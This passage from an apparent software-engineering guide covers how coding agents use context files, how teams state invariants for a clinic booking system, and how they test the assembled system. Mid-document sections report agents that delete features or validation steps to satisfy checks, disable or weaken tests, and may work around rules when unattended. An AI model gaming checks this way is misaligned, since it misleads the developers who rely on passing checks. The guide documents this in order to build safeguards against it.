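Most experiments test context files as a whole and measure whether an agent completes a single task. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 Python projects. The agents attempted each task with no context file, with the developers' file, and with an AI-generated file. Success rates rose by 2.4% on average with the developers' files and fell by 2% with the generated ones, but neither change was statistically significant. Costs rose by as much as 19% with the developers' files and by an average of 23% with the generated ones.

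The agents did follow the instructions. They used uv, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. But overviews of the project didn't help them find the relevant code sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore recommend including only what an agent couldn't learn from the project's existing documentation, such as unusual conventions. Many design decisions meet that standard.

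Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, got a more favourable result on speed. They had Codex recreate 124 pull requests from ten projects, with and without each project's AGENTS.md file. With the file, the median running time was 29% lower and the agent's median output was 17% shorter. The researchers didn't test whether the code was correct. They chose only projects whose files described the conventions and structure, and only changes of up to 100 lines. Either choice might explain why they found savings where Gloaguen and colleagues found extra cost.

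How a team delivers the file seems to matter little for success. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared no guidance, a context file that was always loaded, and files on separate topics that the agent could open when needed. Across 288 runs, Claude Code passed 53% to 56% of the time and Codex 53% to 59%, with no significant difference between the arrangements. But the experiment used only 17 tasks, and Khatri calculates that one of this size would miss even a 30-point difference more than four times in ten.

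Khatri examined runs that narrowly failed and found that the agents had made mistakes of design or logic that no fact in a context file would have prevented. The context file did change how Claude Code worked in one project, where the file included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.7 times per task without the warning, 2.4 times when the file was always loaded, and 1.7 times when it could look the information up.

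These experiments are a poor measure of decision records because the tests check only the task at hand. If an agent built the clinic's waiting list to write directly to slots, the code would still pass the waiting list's tests, so a record that prevented this would show no benefit.

Studies that measure whether code follows the intended design have more encouraging results. In Cervantes, Kazman and Cai (2026), *Improving LLM-assisted code generation through the use of architectural documents*, an agent received the requirements with or without a document describing the architecture. With the document, the code followed the design substantially more closely, and adding an explicit implementation plan further improved the code's correctness and modularity. This agrees with the first section's results, where a prose description of the architecture produced a better structure and a list of design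 constraints reduced violations. Cervantes and colleagues used one agent in three experiments and checked correctness on one main use case, so the size of the benefit in other projects is uncertain.

The wording of a rule may matter too. *Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that every rule that helped by itself was a prohibition, such as "do not refactor unrelated code", while every rule that did harm was a positive instruction, such as "follow code style". This suggests that "never write to slots outside the booking service" would work better than "handle slots consistently". But random rules improved success as much as expert-chosen ones, by 13.8 percentage points on a selected set of tasks, so part of the benefit may have little to do with what the rules require.

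An agent may also follow a rule at the start of a session and then stop. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) told Claude Code to put a particular comment at the start of every function, or named block of code, that it wrote or changed. Over 1,650 sessions, the odds that it complied fell by about 5.6% with each additional function, though the decline wasn't constant and much of it came within the first three or four functions.

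McMillan noticed this pattern during the analysis without having set out to test it, and it appeared in only two of the three tasks that required many functions. Adding a comment is also much simpler than respecting a design decision. Still, the result is a reason to keep sessions short and to compare the finished work with the current design decisions.

McMillan also varied the length of the context file from 25 to 500 lines, moved the instruction within it, added other files and put a contradictory instruction in one of them. None of these changes had a detectable effect. The instruction always stayed in the main file, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a team moves a rule to another file. The results suggest that a team shouldn't expect better compliance just from shortening the file, though a shorter file may still save money.

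### When the guidance is out of date

An agent that follows written guidance will also follow guidance that is wrong. In *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Treude and Baltes (2026) searched context files for names, such as those of functions and scripts, that were in the code when the team first saved the file but had since disappeared. They found at least one in 23.0% of 356 repositories. Their method flagged only 1.27% of all the references they checked, and when one researcher examined 50 of the flagged references by hand, 64% were real errors. The method also misses names that a team added to the file later, so 23.0% is a rough figure.

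Ghimire and Damian checked whether the folders and files named in context files existed. They estimate that 2.2% of these references were wrong, compared with 3.5% in READMEs, which are written for people. When a code change made a reference outdated, somebody eventually fixed it 61% of the time, usually in the same commit as the change. People seem to maintain these simple descriptions fairly well, but many rules about which parts of the code may depend on which others were already false when they were written.

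Even a few errors in a context file can do damage. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the context file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might specify an error message format that the code no longer used. Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5, and Codex, running GPT-6 Sol, each added a feature that required four or five such choices. In half of the 320 runs, the researchers also gave the agent a corrective sentence.

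In the 160 runs without the sentence, 90.1% of the agents' choices followed the outdated file and 4.2% followed the code. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex mentioned the conflict in only two runs. In 20 runs, Codex rewrote working code to match the file. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

Xu and Wu attribute this to how the agent receives the two sources. The software passes the context file to the model as an instruction, but the code arrives as the output of a tool that reads files. Developers train models to rank instructions above such output, so that hostile text in a file or web page can't take control of the model. If this explanation is right, a decision record that the agent opens with a tool also ranks below instructions. The rule should therefore appear in the context file, and the record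 should hold the reasons and details.

The corrective sentence was an instruction to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" where code and documentation disagreed, and to report each inconsistency. With it, 91.4% of choices followed the code, neither agent rewrote existing code, and the tests passed in every run. In all 160 runs, the agents also reported the conflicts they found.

This remedy suits a file that has fallen behind the code, the only case Xu and Wu tested, but a new decision can be ahead of the code. On the day the clinic adopts ADR 4, its calendar still holds local times, so an agent that gives the existing code priority would write the next feature in local time too. The request to report inconsistencies is safer because it lets a person decide whether to change the code or the record. The record's status can also note which parts of the system don't comply yet.

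Several habits make stale guidance less likely. Whoever changes a decision can update the index in the same pull request, removing superseded records so that an agent doesn't mistake them for current ones. Whenever the code changes, a team can also run the name check that Treude and Baltes used. Microsoft (2026) advises against repeating rules that a tool already enforces and against listing all of a project's folders, since such lists soon go out of date and an agent can look up the folders in seconds.

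The "reconsider if" line helps when circumstances change but the code doesn't. Comparing names would never reveal that a branch in Spain has made ADR 4 inadequate, because the record and the code would still agree.

### Checking code against the records

A model can also compare code with the decisions directly. Su and colleagues tried this with 980 decision records from 109 large, active projects. For each decision, their software picked out the five code passages that seemed closest to it in content. One AI model read the decision and the passages, then judged whether the code complied, didn't comply or gave too little information to tell. Three other models reviewed that judgement. Two human experts independently checked a sample, and a third settled their disagreements.

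The best models were more than 90% accurate on that sample. They did well when the decision was clear and directly visible in the code. They struggled when it depended on how the team had set up its servers, on knowledge held within the organisation, or, most importantly for whole-system flaws, on interactions between different parts of the program.

Su and colleagues used small models from 2024 and 2025, with 7.6 to 14.8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Today's leading models are far more capable, and a coding agent can search the whole project instead of reading five passages. Such an agent would probably do better, though it still couldn't find an arrangement that exists only in the clinic's contract with its text-message provider.

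The five passages can't establish that the code follows a decision such as ADR 5. All five might send their requests to the booking service, as the record requires, while a sixth writes to slots directly. The model would then have good evidence that the code complies, but two patients could still get the same appointment. Ruling that out requires checking every place in the program that can write to a slot.

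## Stating invariants and checking them automatically

An invariant is a statement that must stay true through every change to the system, such as "Only the booking service writes to slots." A model that reads five passages of code can't confirm this, but an ordinary program can search every file for violations each time someone proposes a change. The reviewer of a new feature then doesn't have to remember the old rules. Such a check would have helped in Sagenschneider's experiment, where the agent wrote correct changes but kept breaking earlier ones.

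### Finding and phrasing an invariant

Many invariants are already written in the specification and the decision records, in sentences that contain "never", "always", "only" or "at most". The developer can find others by asking, after each fault, which automatically checked statement would have prevented it. An agent can also draft a list, but if it works from the code, it may describe what the code happens to do. A person should therefore check whether each statement has to be true.

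An invariant has to be specific enough to determine whether a given change complies. "Handle slots safely" is too vague, because two reviewers could disagree about the same change. *Harness-IF* (2026), a benchmark of how well coding agents follow instructions, uses only rules narrow enough for a judge to mark as pass, fail or not applicable. In *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, Yu and colleagues also first checked whether a design constraint applied to a change, then whether the change satisfied it.

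*AgentGuard* (2026), a method for deriving rules from coding agents' past mistakes, gives each rule a trigger, a forbidden action, any exceptions, a safe alternative and the stage of work where it applies. In that form, the clinic's rule might read:

Code outside the booking service that needs to fill or free a slot must send the service a request instead of writing to the calendar directly, unless the developer has approved a one-off data repair. This rule should be applied before merging any change.

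The exception keeps the rule from blocking a legitimate repair, and the alternative saves an agent from having to guess what to do after the check rejects its work.

### Four kinds of invariant

| Kind | Clinic example | Main enforcement | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A slot holds at most one confirmed appointment | Database constraint, or a type | Promises made to patients outside the database |
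| Structure | Only the booking service writes to slots | Import check or custom lint | Code that reaches the database without an import |
| Behaviour over time | A cancelled appointment never produces a reminder | Property-based test | Sequences of events that the test didn't try |
| Resource limit | The system sends at most 300 texts a day | Runtime assertion | Anything before the program runs |

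A database constraint is a rule stored in the database, which rejects any write that would break it. It protects the data from invalid writes by any code, including code added later, whereas a check inside a booking page covers only writes made through that page.

A type is a label on a value that a tool checks before the program runs. The clinic could give UTC times and British local times different types. The tool would then have rejected the code that passed the calendar's local times to the reminder service, which accepts UTC. But the fault would return if a developer marked a local time as UTC at the point where the program reads the calendar.

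An import check reads the lines where one file brings in code from another and reports any forbidden connection. A lint is a program that scans code for unwanted patterns, and many lints accept custom rules. OpenAI's layered dependency rules, which a later section describes, are invariants of this kind. An import check would miss a waiting list that sends commands directly to the database. The clinic can close that gap by giving each service its own database account and letting only the booking service's account write to the calendar.

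Rules about behaviour over time depend on the order of events, so a single record can't show whether they held. A test has to run sequences of events and look for one that breaks a rule, as in the next example.

A runtime assertion tests a condition while the program runs and stops the operation, or raises an alarm, if the condition is false. Before sending each text message, the clinic's program could count the messages already sent that day and block the 301st. This check finds the fault late, but it limits the damage from, say, a loop that texts the same patient all night.

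### The slot rule, step by step

Suppose the clinic's database has a table with one row for each appointment, giving the slot, the patient and the status. If each slot instead had a single field for a name, Mr Evans's name would overwrite Mrs Shah's, and the database would have no record that both had been promised the slot.

The developer first searches the table for slots that already have two confirmed appointments, and the clinic's staff sort out any they find. Then the developer adds the constraint. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, it takes one command:

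```sql
CREATE UNIQUE INDEX one_confirmed_per_slot
ON appointments (slot_id)
WHERE status = 'confirmed';
```

The command prevents two confirmed appointments from having the same slot number. The last line excludes cancelled appointments, so somebody else can take their slots. PostgreSQL would not create the constraint if the table still contained any double bookings.

With the constraint in place, the race from the first section ends differently. The booking page and the waiting list both find the 10:00 slot free. The booking page adds a row for Mrs Shah. The waiting list tries to add one for Mr Evans, and the database returns an error. The developer has to decide how to handle that error, here by keeping Mr Evans in the queue and sending him nothing. The constraint can't ensure this, because if the waiting list sends its confirmation before it writes to the database, Mr Evans will still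 turn up at 10:00.

A property-based test can cover the rest by checking a property of a program on many generated inputs, as Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*. Such a test needs the property, a generator of valid inputs, and an oracle that checks whether a result is correct. The clinic's developer could build one as follows.

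1. **State the property.** No slot ever has two confirmed appointments, and the system sends a confirmation only for an appointment that is already in the calendar.
2. **Write the generator.** It produces random sequences of events: a patient cancels, the booking page looks for a free slot, the waiting list looks for one, and either of them writes a name. Looking and writing have to be separate events. If the test treats a booking as one event, the booking page always finishes before the waiting list starts, and the race never happens.
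3. **Write the oracle.** After every event, the test reads the appointments and the sent messages and compares them with the property. Nobody has to work out the correct calendar for each sequence in advance.
4. **Run it on the old code.** The test may first fail on a sequence of thirty events. Many tools then remove events for as long as the failure persists. Starting from a free slot, four remain: the page looks, the waiting list looks, the page writes, the waiting list writes.
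5. **Run it on the repaired code, and keep it.** If the developer has added the constraint but the waiting list still sends its confirmation too early, the test fails on the second half of the property. Once it passes, it runs on every later pull request.

The constraint rules out double rows in every case, while the test tries only some of the possible sequences. The clinic needs both, because the test also covers behaviour that the constraint can't check.

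AI models can write all three parts of such a test. Naziri and colleagues tried two AI test writers on ten programs, including databases and compilers, and filed 180 bug reports. Forty-four duplicated reports that other people had filed after the models' training data ended. Maintainers confirmed 65 of the other 136 and fixed 23. The developer's time is therefore best spent on the property, since a test generated from faulty code may define the fault as correct behavior.

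### Three modes of enforcement

An invariant protects little if the agent can ignore it or turn off its check. In *Introducing Consort* (2026), Hartman, of the data company Databricks, distinguishes three ways development frameworks hold coding agents to a discipline.

Enforcement by persuasion relies on instructions that the model may ignore. Hartman's example is superpowers, a set of written skills for agents that includes a strict rule to write tests first. A line about slots in the clinic's AGENTS.md file would work the same way.

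In enforcement by front-loaded structure, the team puts its effort into a strong specification and plan, then trusts the agent to follow them. Hartman puts GitHub's Spec Kit in this category because its tests are optional and its constitution is prose that no program checks. The clinic could approve a plan that routes every booking through one service and never find out that the code didn't follow it.

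The remaining mode uses controls the agent cannot edit. In Consort, Hartman's own framework, an ordinary program decides the order of the steps, and a person approves each decision before the work advances. The framework locks the tests for the current piece of work and flags any attempt to delete or weaken them. It records success only when the tests pass on a temporary copy of a real database, whatever the agent reports.

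A team can get much of this protection without Consort by running the checks on a server outside the agent's session, allowing a merge only if they pass, and requiring a named person to approve any edit to the files that define the checks. A person should also approve changes to the database's structure, because an agent that can make those changes can also remove the database's constraints.

Strict controls have drawbacks. Consort needs a database and more machinery than its rivals, and it works with fewer agents. Hartman considers it a poor choice for a throwaway prototype. The paper compares the frameworks' features but doesn't measure the software they produce. Hartman treats the claim that enforcement produces better code as a hypothesis and proposes an experiment to test it.

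### Rules that were false from the start

Ghimire and Damian checked 41,090 path references in context files from 3,346 open-source projects and estimated that about 2.2% were wrong. Their program couldn't find 5.3% of the paths, but many of those were placeholders or examples.

The researchers also looked for dependency rules, which state what one part of a program may import from another. A keyword search produced 1,645 candidate sentences. Claude Opus 5.5 sorted them and translated the rules into a form a program could check, and a person reviewed each translation. About half of the sentences that stated a rule couldn't be checked, for example because they named parts of the system that didn't correspond to folders. That left 184 rules from 115 projects.

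Of these rules, 33 (18%) were already broken when they were written. For 26 of the 33, all the offending code was older than the project's first context file. Broken rules also tended to stay broken. Before human review removed the false alarms, the program had flagged 51 rules at the start, and it still flagged 50 of them at the end. Only four rules held when written and broke later. The true share of broken rules is probably higher than 18%, because the program had missed a violation in 5 of the 40 apparently intact rules that the researchers inspected.

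Many of these rules seem to describe the design a team wants. One project told agents not to import a library called MUI because "we are actively removing it". The code imported MUI in 132 places when the team wrote the rule and in 74 at the end of the study. Another project banned a library that its code imported in 107 places, and the number didn't change.

Among the study's commits that could have broken a rule, 0.29% of agent-assisted commits did (5 of 1,728), compared with 0.16% of other commits (9 of 5,752). With so few breaks, the difference isn't statistically significant, and the data are consistent with both no difference and a much higher rate for agents. Ghimire and Damian calculate that a firm answer would need about seven times as many commits. The comparison group also probably includes some agent-assisted commits, because some agents leave no trace.

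A team should therefore test an invariant against the existing code before relying on it. This matters more with agents than with people. A person new to the project who found 107 exceptions to a rule would probably ask somebody about it, but the agents in Xu and Wu's experiment usually followed the instruction file when it conflicted with the code.

If the check fails on the existing code, the team can repair the code before adopting the rule, or correct the rule if it is too broad. If the rule is a goal that the existing code doesn't meet yet, the team can list the current violations and have the check reject only new ones. Violations should be removed from this list as they are fixed, and none should be added. The context file should then state the goal, the remaining exceptions and the direction of change, so that an agent knows what new code should look like and doesn't try to convert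 the old code.

### Turning written rules into checks

Writing a check for every rule used to take a lot of work. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a tool that generates checks from an agent's instruction file. The tool keeps the headings above each rule, so that "use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" doesn't apply to the whole project. An AI model rewrites each rule as a self-contained statement and sorts it by what it governs. Other prompts then produce a short program that blocks a forbidden command, searches the code for a forbidden pattern, or examines which files depend on which. For rules that require judgement, a model reviews the change but can only issue a warning.

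Sharma ran the tool on 12 Python projects and obtained 788 checks, which flagged 5,435 possible violations in the existing code. Human reviewers examined a sample of 384 and agreed with about 83%. The false alarms, roughly one in six, are another reason to run a new check on old code and read the results before letting it block anyone's work.

An agent using GPT-5.2 then attempted 300 tasks. When it had only the written instructions, 67.0% of its final changes were free of violations. This rose to 88.3% with feedback from the checks, but was only 50.3% with feedback from another AI model that reviewed the changes against the same instructions. The agent also solved slightly more tasks with the checks (57.3% compared with 53.0%), so obeying the rules doesn't seem to have harmed the work.

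The compliance figures are biased toward the tool, because Sharma measured violations with the same checks that gave the agent feedback, and an agent should score better on checks whose results it has seen. An AI model also wrote the instruction files, drawing on the projects' existing documentation. The small gain in solved tasks is more independent evidence, since it comes from the projects' own tests.

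### What agents do under constraints

More rules can make the assigned work harder. In *Constraint Decay* (2026), Dente, Satriani and Papotti had agents build the same web service many times and ran the same behavioural tests on every version. They added structural requirements in stages, starting with a layered architecture, then a particular database, then a particular library for using it. Among the more capable combinations of model and agent software, the share of test checks that passed fell by an average of 30 percentage points between the loosest and strictest versions, with falls ranging from 17 to 45 points.

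The database requirement caused most of the drop in the pass rate. Requiring PostgreSQL lowered the rate by 19 points and requiring a layered architecture lowered it by 9, while requiring a library for database access lowered it by less than 2. The researchers scored any program that broke a structural rule as zero, but the average drop would still have been 28 points without that penalty. This means the agents mostly built what the rules required, but the programs worked less well.

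Some of this probably reflects extra work, since a service that must use a full database has more places to go wrong. The study also dates from May 2026, and current models would probably do better. But a team that checks only structure could approve a neatly layered program that gives patients the wrong answers. Each structural rule therefore needs behavioural tests alongside it and should prevent a fault that somebody can name.

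Another experiment tested whether agents repair a violation once they know about it. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, planted 31 defects in 25 pull requests to ten open-source projects. Most broke a project-specific rule, such as a ban on one layer importing another. Claude Code worked on each pull request five times alone, told to review the change and fix any problems. It worked on each five more times with findings from a commercial checker, which gave the location of each violation and the goal of the repair. A repair counted only if the code compiled and the new feature remained.

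| Model | Repaired, alone | Repaired, with checker | Feature removed, alone | Feature removed, with checker but no deletion check | Feature removed, with full checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% | 10% | 15% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% | 25% | 23% | 2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% | 35% | 14% | 0% |

Agents working alone often removed the violation by removing the feature. Fable, the largest model, did this in more than a third of its runs. It would have scored 80% instead of 45% if the measure had covered only whether the violation was gone. Reporting the rule violations didn't reliably stop the deletions, which nearly disappeared only when the checker also reported that a file from the pull request was missing. The clinic's check for forbidden writes to slots therefore needs a companion test that the waiting list still fills slots, because deleting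 the waiting list would pass the check.

Precise findings also prevented needless work. Wynter included five pull requests with no defects, and agents working alone changed the code or removed the feature in most of those runs. With the checker, which reported nothing to fix, agents left the code unchanged every time. Part of this difference may come from the instructions, since the agents working alone had to review the change, while those with the checker only had to fix what it reported.

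Wynter's company makes the checker, which already contained the kinds of rules that the defects broke. Agents with the checker could also take a second session. Real projects have less complete rules, so the gains there should be smaller. Still, the experiment gives a good idea of how much knowing the rules helps. Nine free code-analysis tools with their standard settings together found only 8 of the 31 defects, since most of the rules were specific to the projects. Some of those tools accept custom rules, which somebody has to write.

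### Wrong rules, weakened checks and blocked changes

An invariant can hold while the harm it should prevent still happens. The clinic's constraint allows one confirmed appointment per slot, but it doesn't stop somebody from creating two slots for the same doctor at 10:00. Two patients would again arrive together, and every check would pass. The clinic needs the rule that a doctor sees one patient at a time. The developer can find such gaps by asking the receptionist how two patients could still clash even if nobody broke the written rule.

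The check may also be faulty. Deliberately breaking the rule in a scratch copy of the project, to confirm that the check reports the violation, is a simple precaution. It may not reveal that a check finds only some violations. In one of Wynter's pull requests, four calls to a function were broken and the checker reported one. Haiku repaired only that call in four of its five runs, although it had repaired the whole defect every time when working alone. Instructions to the agent should therefore say that the findings may be incomplete and that it should look for similar cases.

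Agents sometimes weaken a check to make it pass. Hartman cites reports of agents disabling or deleting tests. Less obvious ways include adding a comment that tells the lint to skip a line, putting a file on the list of exceptions, or raising a limit from 300 texts to 3,000. A reviewer should treat each of these as a change to the rule and ask for a reason. A repair can also weaken the code while leaving the checks unchanged. In Wynter's experiment, 21 of the apparent repairs to Python code removed a validation step that the pull request had added. Removing the step satisfied the rule about layers, and the deletion check missed it because the file was still there.

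A correct check can also block a sound change. Suppose the clinic wants to offer flu vaccinations to ten patients in one slot. The constraint rejects the second patient, and an agent told to make the feature work might create ten slots for the same time, which satisfies the constraint but defeats its purpose. The developer should instead change the invariant openly, in its own pull request with a new decision record. "At most one appointment" would become "at most as many appointments as the slot has places", which a uniqueness constraint can't express, so the enforcement has to change too. Such changes can be large; a later section describes a project that removed a core invariant across 189 files.

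Even Consort's locked tests can change when a later feature legitimately replaces earlier behaviour. A designated step may rewrite only the affected tests, and the framework then checks the result again.

How strictly a tool should read a vague rule depends on whether someone is available to correct it. Sharma's tool reads "use pnpm", which names one package manager, as a ban on three alternatives throughout the project. Sharma argues that developers can override a false alarm, whereas unnoticed violations accumulate. This approach works when a developer is there to respond, but an agent running overnight may stop or look for a way around the rule. It is safer to block a change only when the rule is exact, and otherwise to issue a warning that a person reads before the merge.

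## Testing the assembled system

The clinic's database now rejects a second confirmed appointment in the same slot, but the developer still doesn't know whether patients can book at all, or whether their reminders give the right time. To find out, the developer has to run the parts together and check what a patient would see.

### What is real in each kind of test

Developers distinguish four kinds of test by how much of the system runs. A unit test runs one small part alone. A contract test takes two parts that exchange data and checks each one separately against a written agreement about that data. An integration test runs two or more parts together and checks how they interact. An end-to-end test operates the complete system from outside, as a user would.

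| Test | What is real | What is simulated | Whole-system flaws it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | One function or class | Everything around it | Almost none |
| Contract | One side of a connection at a time | The other side | Clashing assumptions, if the agreement covers them |
| Integration | Two or more parts, usually with the database | The rest of the system, and outside services | Clashing assumptions, races and broken global rules among those parts |
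| End-to-end | The whole system, including its screens | Outside services, and sometimes the clock | All of these, plus missing links between features, and speed or security faults |

Contract tests are quick because each part can be tested without the other running. But they would miss the reminder fault if the agreement specified only "the calendar supplies a time, such as 10:00", since both parts comply with that. If the agreement specified a time in UTC, the original calendar would fail its half of the test. No contract test can reveal the double booking, which happens only when both services run at once.

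An end-to-end test needs many simulated users to find speed faults. The developer could have 400 simulated patients open the booking page at once and check that it still responds within two seconds. A test for the security fault in the first section, where a log exposed the addresses of private documents, could open a private document, then sign in as a contractor and search the log for that document's address. Someone has to think of the danger before writing either test.

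End-to-end tests are slow, and when one fails, it is hard to tell which part caused the failure. Teams therefore usually write many unit tests and only a few end-to-end tests.

### Choosing and building the tests

The developer starts by choosing a few journeys, complete tasks that a user carries out, because testing every combination of parts soon becomes impractical. Ten parts form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. The best journeys to test are those that involve several parts using the same data and whose failure would hurt somebody. For the clinic, three would be enough: booking an appointment, passing a cancelled slot to the waiting list, and getting a reminder.

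The test scenarios come from the acceptance criteria. When a criterion is written in given-when-then form, the starting situation becomes the test's setup, the event becomes its action and the expected result becomes its check. The test should check what the patient receives. In the clinic's original system, a test that read the calendar entry would have found 10:00 and passed, even though the patient's phone showed 11:00.

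The test should run real components wherever possible, including the database product that the live system uses. Yu and colleagues give an example from Django, a framework for building websites. Django's developers accepted a fix for duplicate results, then reversed it because it didn't handle duplicates correctly with PostgreSQL. When the researchers gave an agent the same problem, it used the same fix and passed every test in the benchmark.

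The test database also needs realistic data. The temporary copies in Hartman's framework hold production-like data and share storage with the original until the data changes, so copying even a large database takes little time. A clinic would have to disguise its patients' details first. It would also need to replace the text-message provider with a stand-in that only records messages, so the tests don't text real patients.

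Once a scenario passes, the team keeps it as a regression test and runs it again after later changes. Sagenschneider's agent, which kept breaking older rules, had no such tests. As with other checks, a person should approve any change to a scenario. An agent can also explore the running application, as in an OpenAI project described later.

### Two tests for the clinic

The tests below are in Python, with the details of the clinic's system hidden behind readable names. The lines that begin with "assert" are the checks. In the first test, Mrs Shah and the waiting list compete for one slot:

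```python
def test_a_slot_goes_to_one_patient():
    slot = clinic.add_slot("Tuesday 10:00")
    waiting_list.add("Evans")

    run_at_same_time(
        lambda: booking_page.book(slot, "Shah"),
        lambda: waiting_list.fill(slot),
    )

    holders = calendar.confirmed_patients(slot)
    assert len(holders) == 1
    assert texts.confirmations_for(slot) == holders
```

The test uses the real booking page, waiting list and database. The first check fails if both patients get the slot. It also fails if neither does, which could happen if a clumsy fix makes each service give way to the other. The second check fails if the database holds only Mrs Shah's appointment but Mr Evans also got a confirmation.

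The other test follows an appointment from the booking page to the patient's phone, in winter and in summer:

```python
def test_reminder_gives_clinic_time():
    for month in ["January", "July"]:
        slot = clinic.add_slot(f"14 {month} 2027 10:00")
        booking_page.book(slot, "Shah")
        clock.set(f"13 {month} 2027 12:00")
        reminders.send_due()
        assert "10:00" in texts.reminder_for(slot)
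```

The July case exposes the original fault. After the move to UTC, it would also catch a failure to convert the time back, since the text would then give 09:00. The check has to look specifically for a reminder. The booking confirmation also contains "10:00", so a test that accepted any message to Mrs Shah would pass even if the clinic never sent a reminder.

The test simulates the clock, but the computer running it should use the same time zone as the live server. Servers often run on UTC, while a British developer's laptop runs on British time, so code that reads the computer's time zone can behave differently on each.

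### Races that rarely show and tests that fail for no reason

One run of the first test proves little, because the two requests may arrive a few milliseconds too far apart to trigger the race. Suppose the race shows in 1% of runs. The chance of missing it in *n* independent runs is 0.99ⁿ, so the developer needs 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At ten seconds each, those runs take about 50 minutes. If the race showed in only 0.1% of runs, 299 runs would still miss it about 74% of the time.

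Forcing the timing is more efficient. The developer can make each service pause after checking the slot and continue only when both have checked. The old code then fails every time. The pause needs a time limit, because in the repaired system one service may be unable to check until the other has finished. This method only works for a race the developer already suspects, so repeated runs and the property-based test from the previous section are still useful for finding other races.

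Some tests, which developers call flaky, occasionally fail when nothing is wrong. Common causes are tests that share data, depend on today's date or wait a fixed number of seconds for something slow. Suppose a project has 200 tests that each fail falsely 0.5% of the time. If the failures are independent, about 63% of full test runs (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰) raise a false alarm, and people learn to ignore failures.

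A common remedy is to rerun each failed test automatically and accept a pass on the second attempt. In this example, that raises the share of clean runs to 99.5%. But it also hides races, because a race that shows in 1% of runs would have to show twice in a row to fail the test, which happens once in 10,000 times. Somebody should investigate any test that passes only on its second attempt.

### When stand-ins replace too much

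Simulated parts make tests faster and more predictable, so a coding agent can easily produce many passing tests that never run the real parts together. Developers often call any simulated part a mock, but strictly, a mock checks that the code under test calls it as expected, while a fake is a simplified working version, such as a small in-memory database. If a simulated part behaves differently from the real one, the test can pass while the system fails. For example, the clinic's faulty reminder service would have passed a test with a simulated calendar that supplied UTC.

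Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined 1.2 million commits made in 2025 to 2,168 repositories with configuration files for coding agents. They found that 23% of agents' commits added or changed test files, compared with 13% of other commits. Among the commits that touched tests, 36% of those by agents added stand-ins (mocks), compared with 26% of the rest.

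Part of that gap comes from differences between projects. In repositories with 10 to 49 agent commits, the typical rates were 27% for agents and 24% for others, a negligible difference. In repositories with at least 50, the rates were 36% and 28%, which the researchers class as a small effect. Agents also used the mock type almost exclusively, while other developers often used fakes too.

Hora and Robbes identified stand-ins by searching the code for words such as "mock" and "fake". Their study shows that agents used more stand-ins, but not that they used too many, because the researchers didn't judge whether each one was appropriate or whether it caused the tests to miss faults. They recommend adding guidance on mocking to context files. For the clinic, one line would cover most of that guidance: "In integration tests, replace only the text-message provider and the clock."

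### Where the expected result comes from

A test also needs a way to determine the correct result, called a test oracle. In the reminder test, the oracle is the "10:00" that a person took from the acceptance criterion. If the test had instead calculated the expected time with the reminder service's own conversion code, the expected and actual times would have had the same error and the test would have passed.

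The same thing can happen on a larger scale when one model writes the specification, the code and the tests. Suppose the clinic's manager says that patients can cancel "up to the day before", meaning until midnight. The agent takes this to mean 24 hours' notice. It writes that into the specification, builds a page that refuses later cancellations, and adds a test to check that the page refuses them. The code and test match the specification, so every test passes. But a patient with an appointment at 10:00 on Tuesday can't cancel at 15:00 on Monday, so the slot goes unused. If the manager had seen that example before the agent built the page, the mistake would have been obvious.

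*The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) makes a similar argument about AI reviewers. A reviewer given only the code has nothing to check it against, so it has to guess what the code should do. A second reviewer helps most if it makes different mistakes. If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults, both miss only 1% when their misses are independent, but 10% when they miss the same faults. Models trained on similar data are likely to share some gaps. A model from another company reduces the overlap, but it still has no information about what the clinic wants.

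Zietsman tested this with small functions that each contained one planted bug. Claude found all five textbook bugs every time, including an error in the leap-year rule. It had more trouble with bugs that broke a professional convention. For example, one function estimated interest rates between two known points by a method that bond markets don't use, and Claude missed the bug in all five attempts.

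An early version of that experiment accidentally showed the benefit of writing conventions down. Comments in the code stated each convention, so the reviewer could check the code against them. Zietsman had to replace those comments with neutral ones to test what the model knew by itself.

In the last experiment, four AI reviewers from three model families each reviewed five such functions five times. They found the bug in 57 of the 100 reviews. None of them noticed that one function broke a medical coding rule that the external cause of an injury can't be the main diagnosis. In another function, someone had swapped the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft. Gemini caught this every time, but Claude called the swapped figures correct in all five reviews.

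Tests written in advance caught every bug, but that means little, because they targeted a few artificial bugs that Zietsman already knew about. The pattern of bugs the models missed is more useful. It suggests that models review general programming well and are less reliable on specialist rules. Newer models have probably learned more published rules, but they would not learn from general training how the clinic's manager wants cancellations to work.

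The person who knows the rule being tested should supply or approve the expected results for cases where a mistake would matter. Other independent sources include a published standard, a hand calculation, and an older program that people already trust.

### Having AI draft the scenarios

A person doesn't have to write every test. *Streamlining Acceptance Test Generation for Mobile Applications Through Large Language Models* (Fonseca, Lima and Faria, 2025) presents a tool that drafts tests for BMW's customer app, which has more than 170 screens. The tool reads a request from the team's issue tracker, the related code changes and a map of the routes between screens. It then writes given-when-then scenarios and separate scripts that operate the app.

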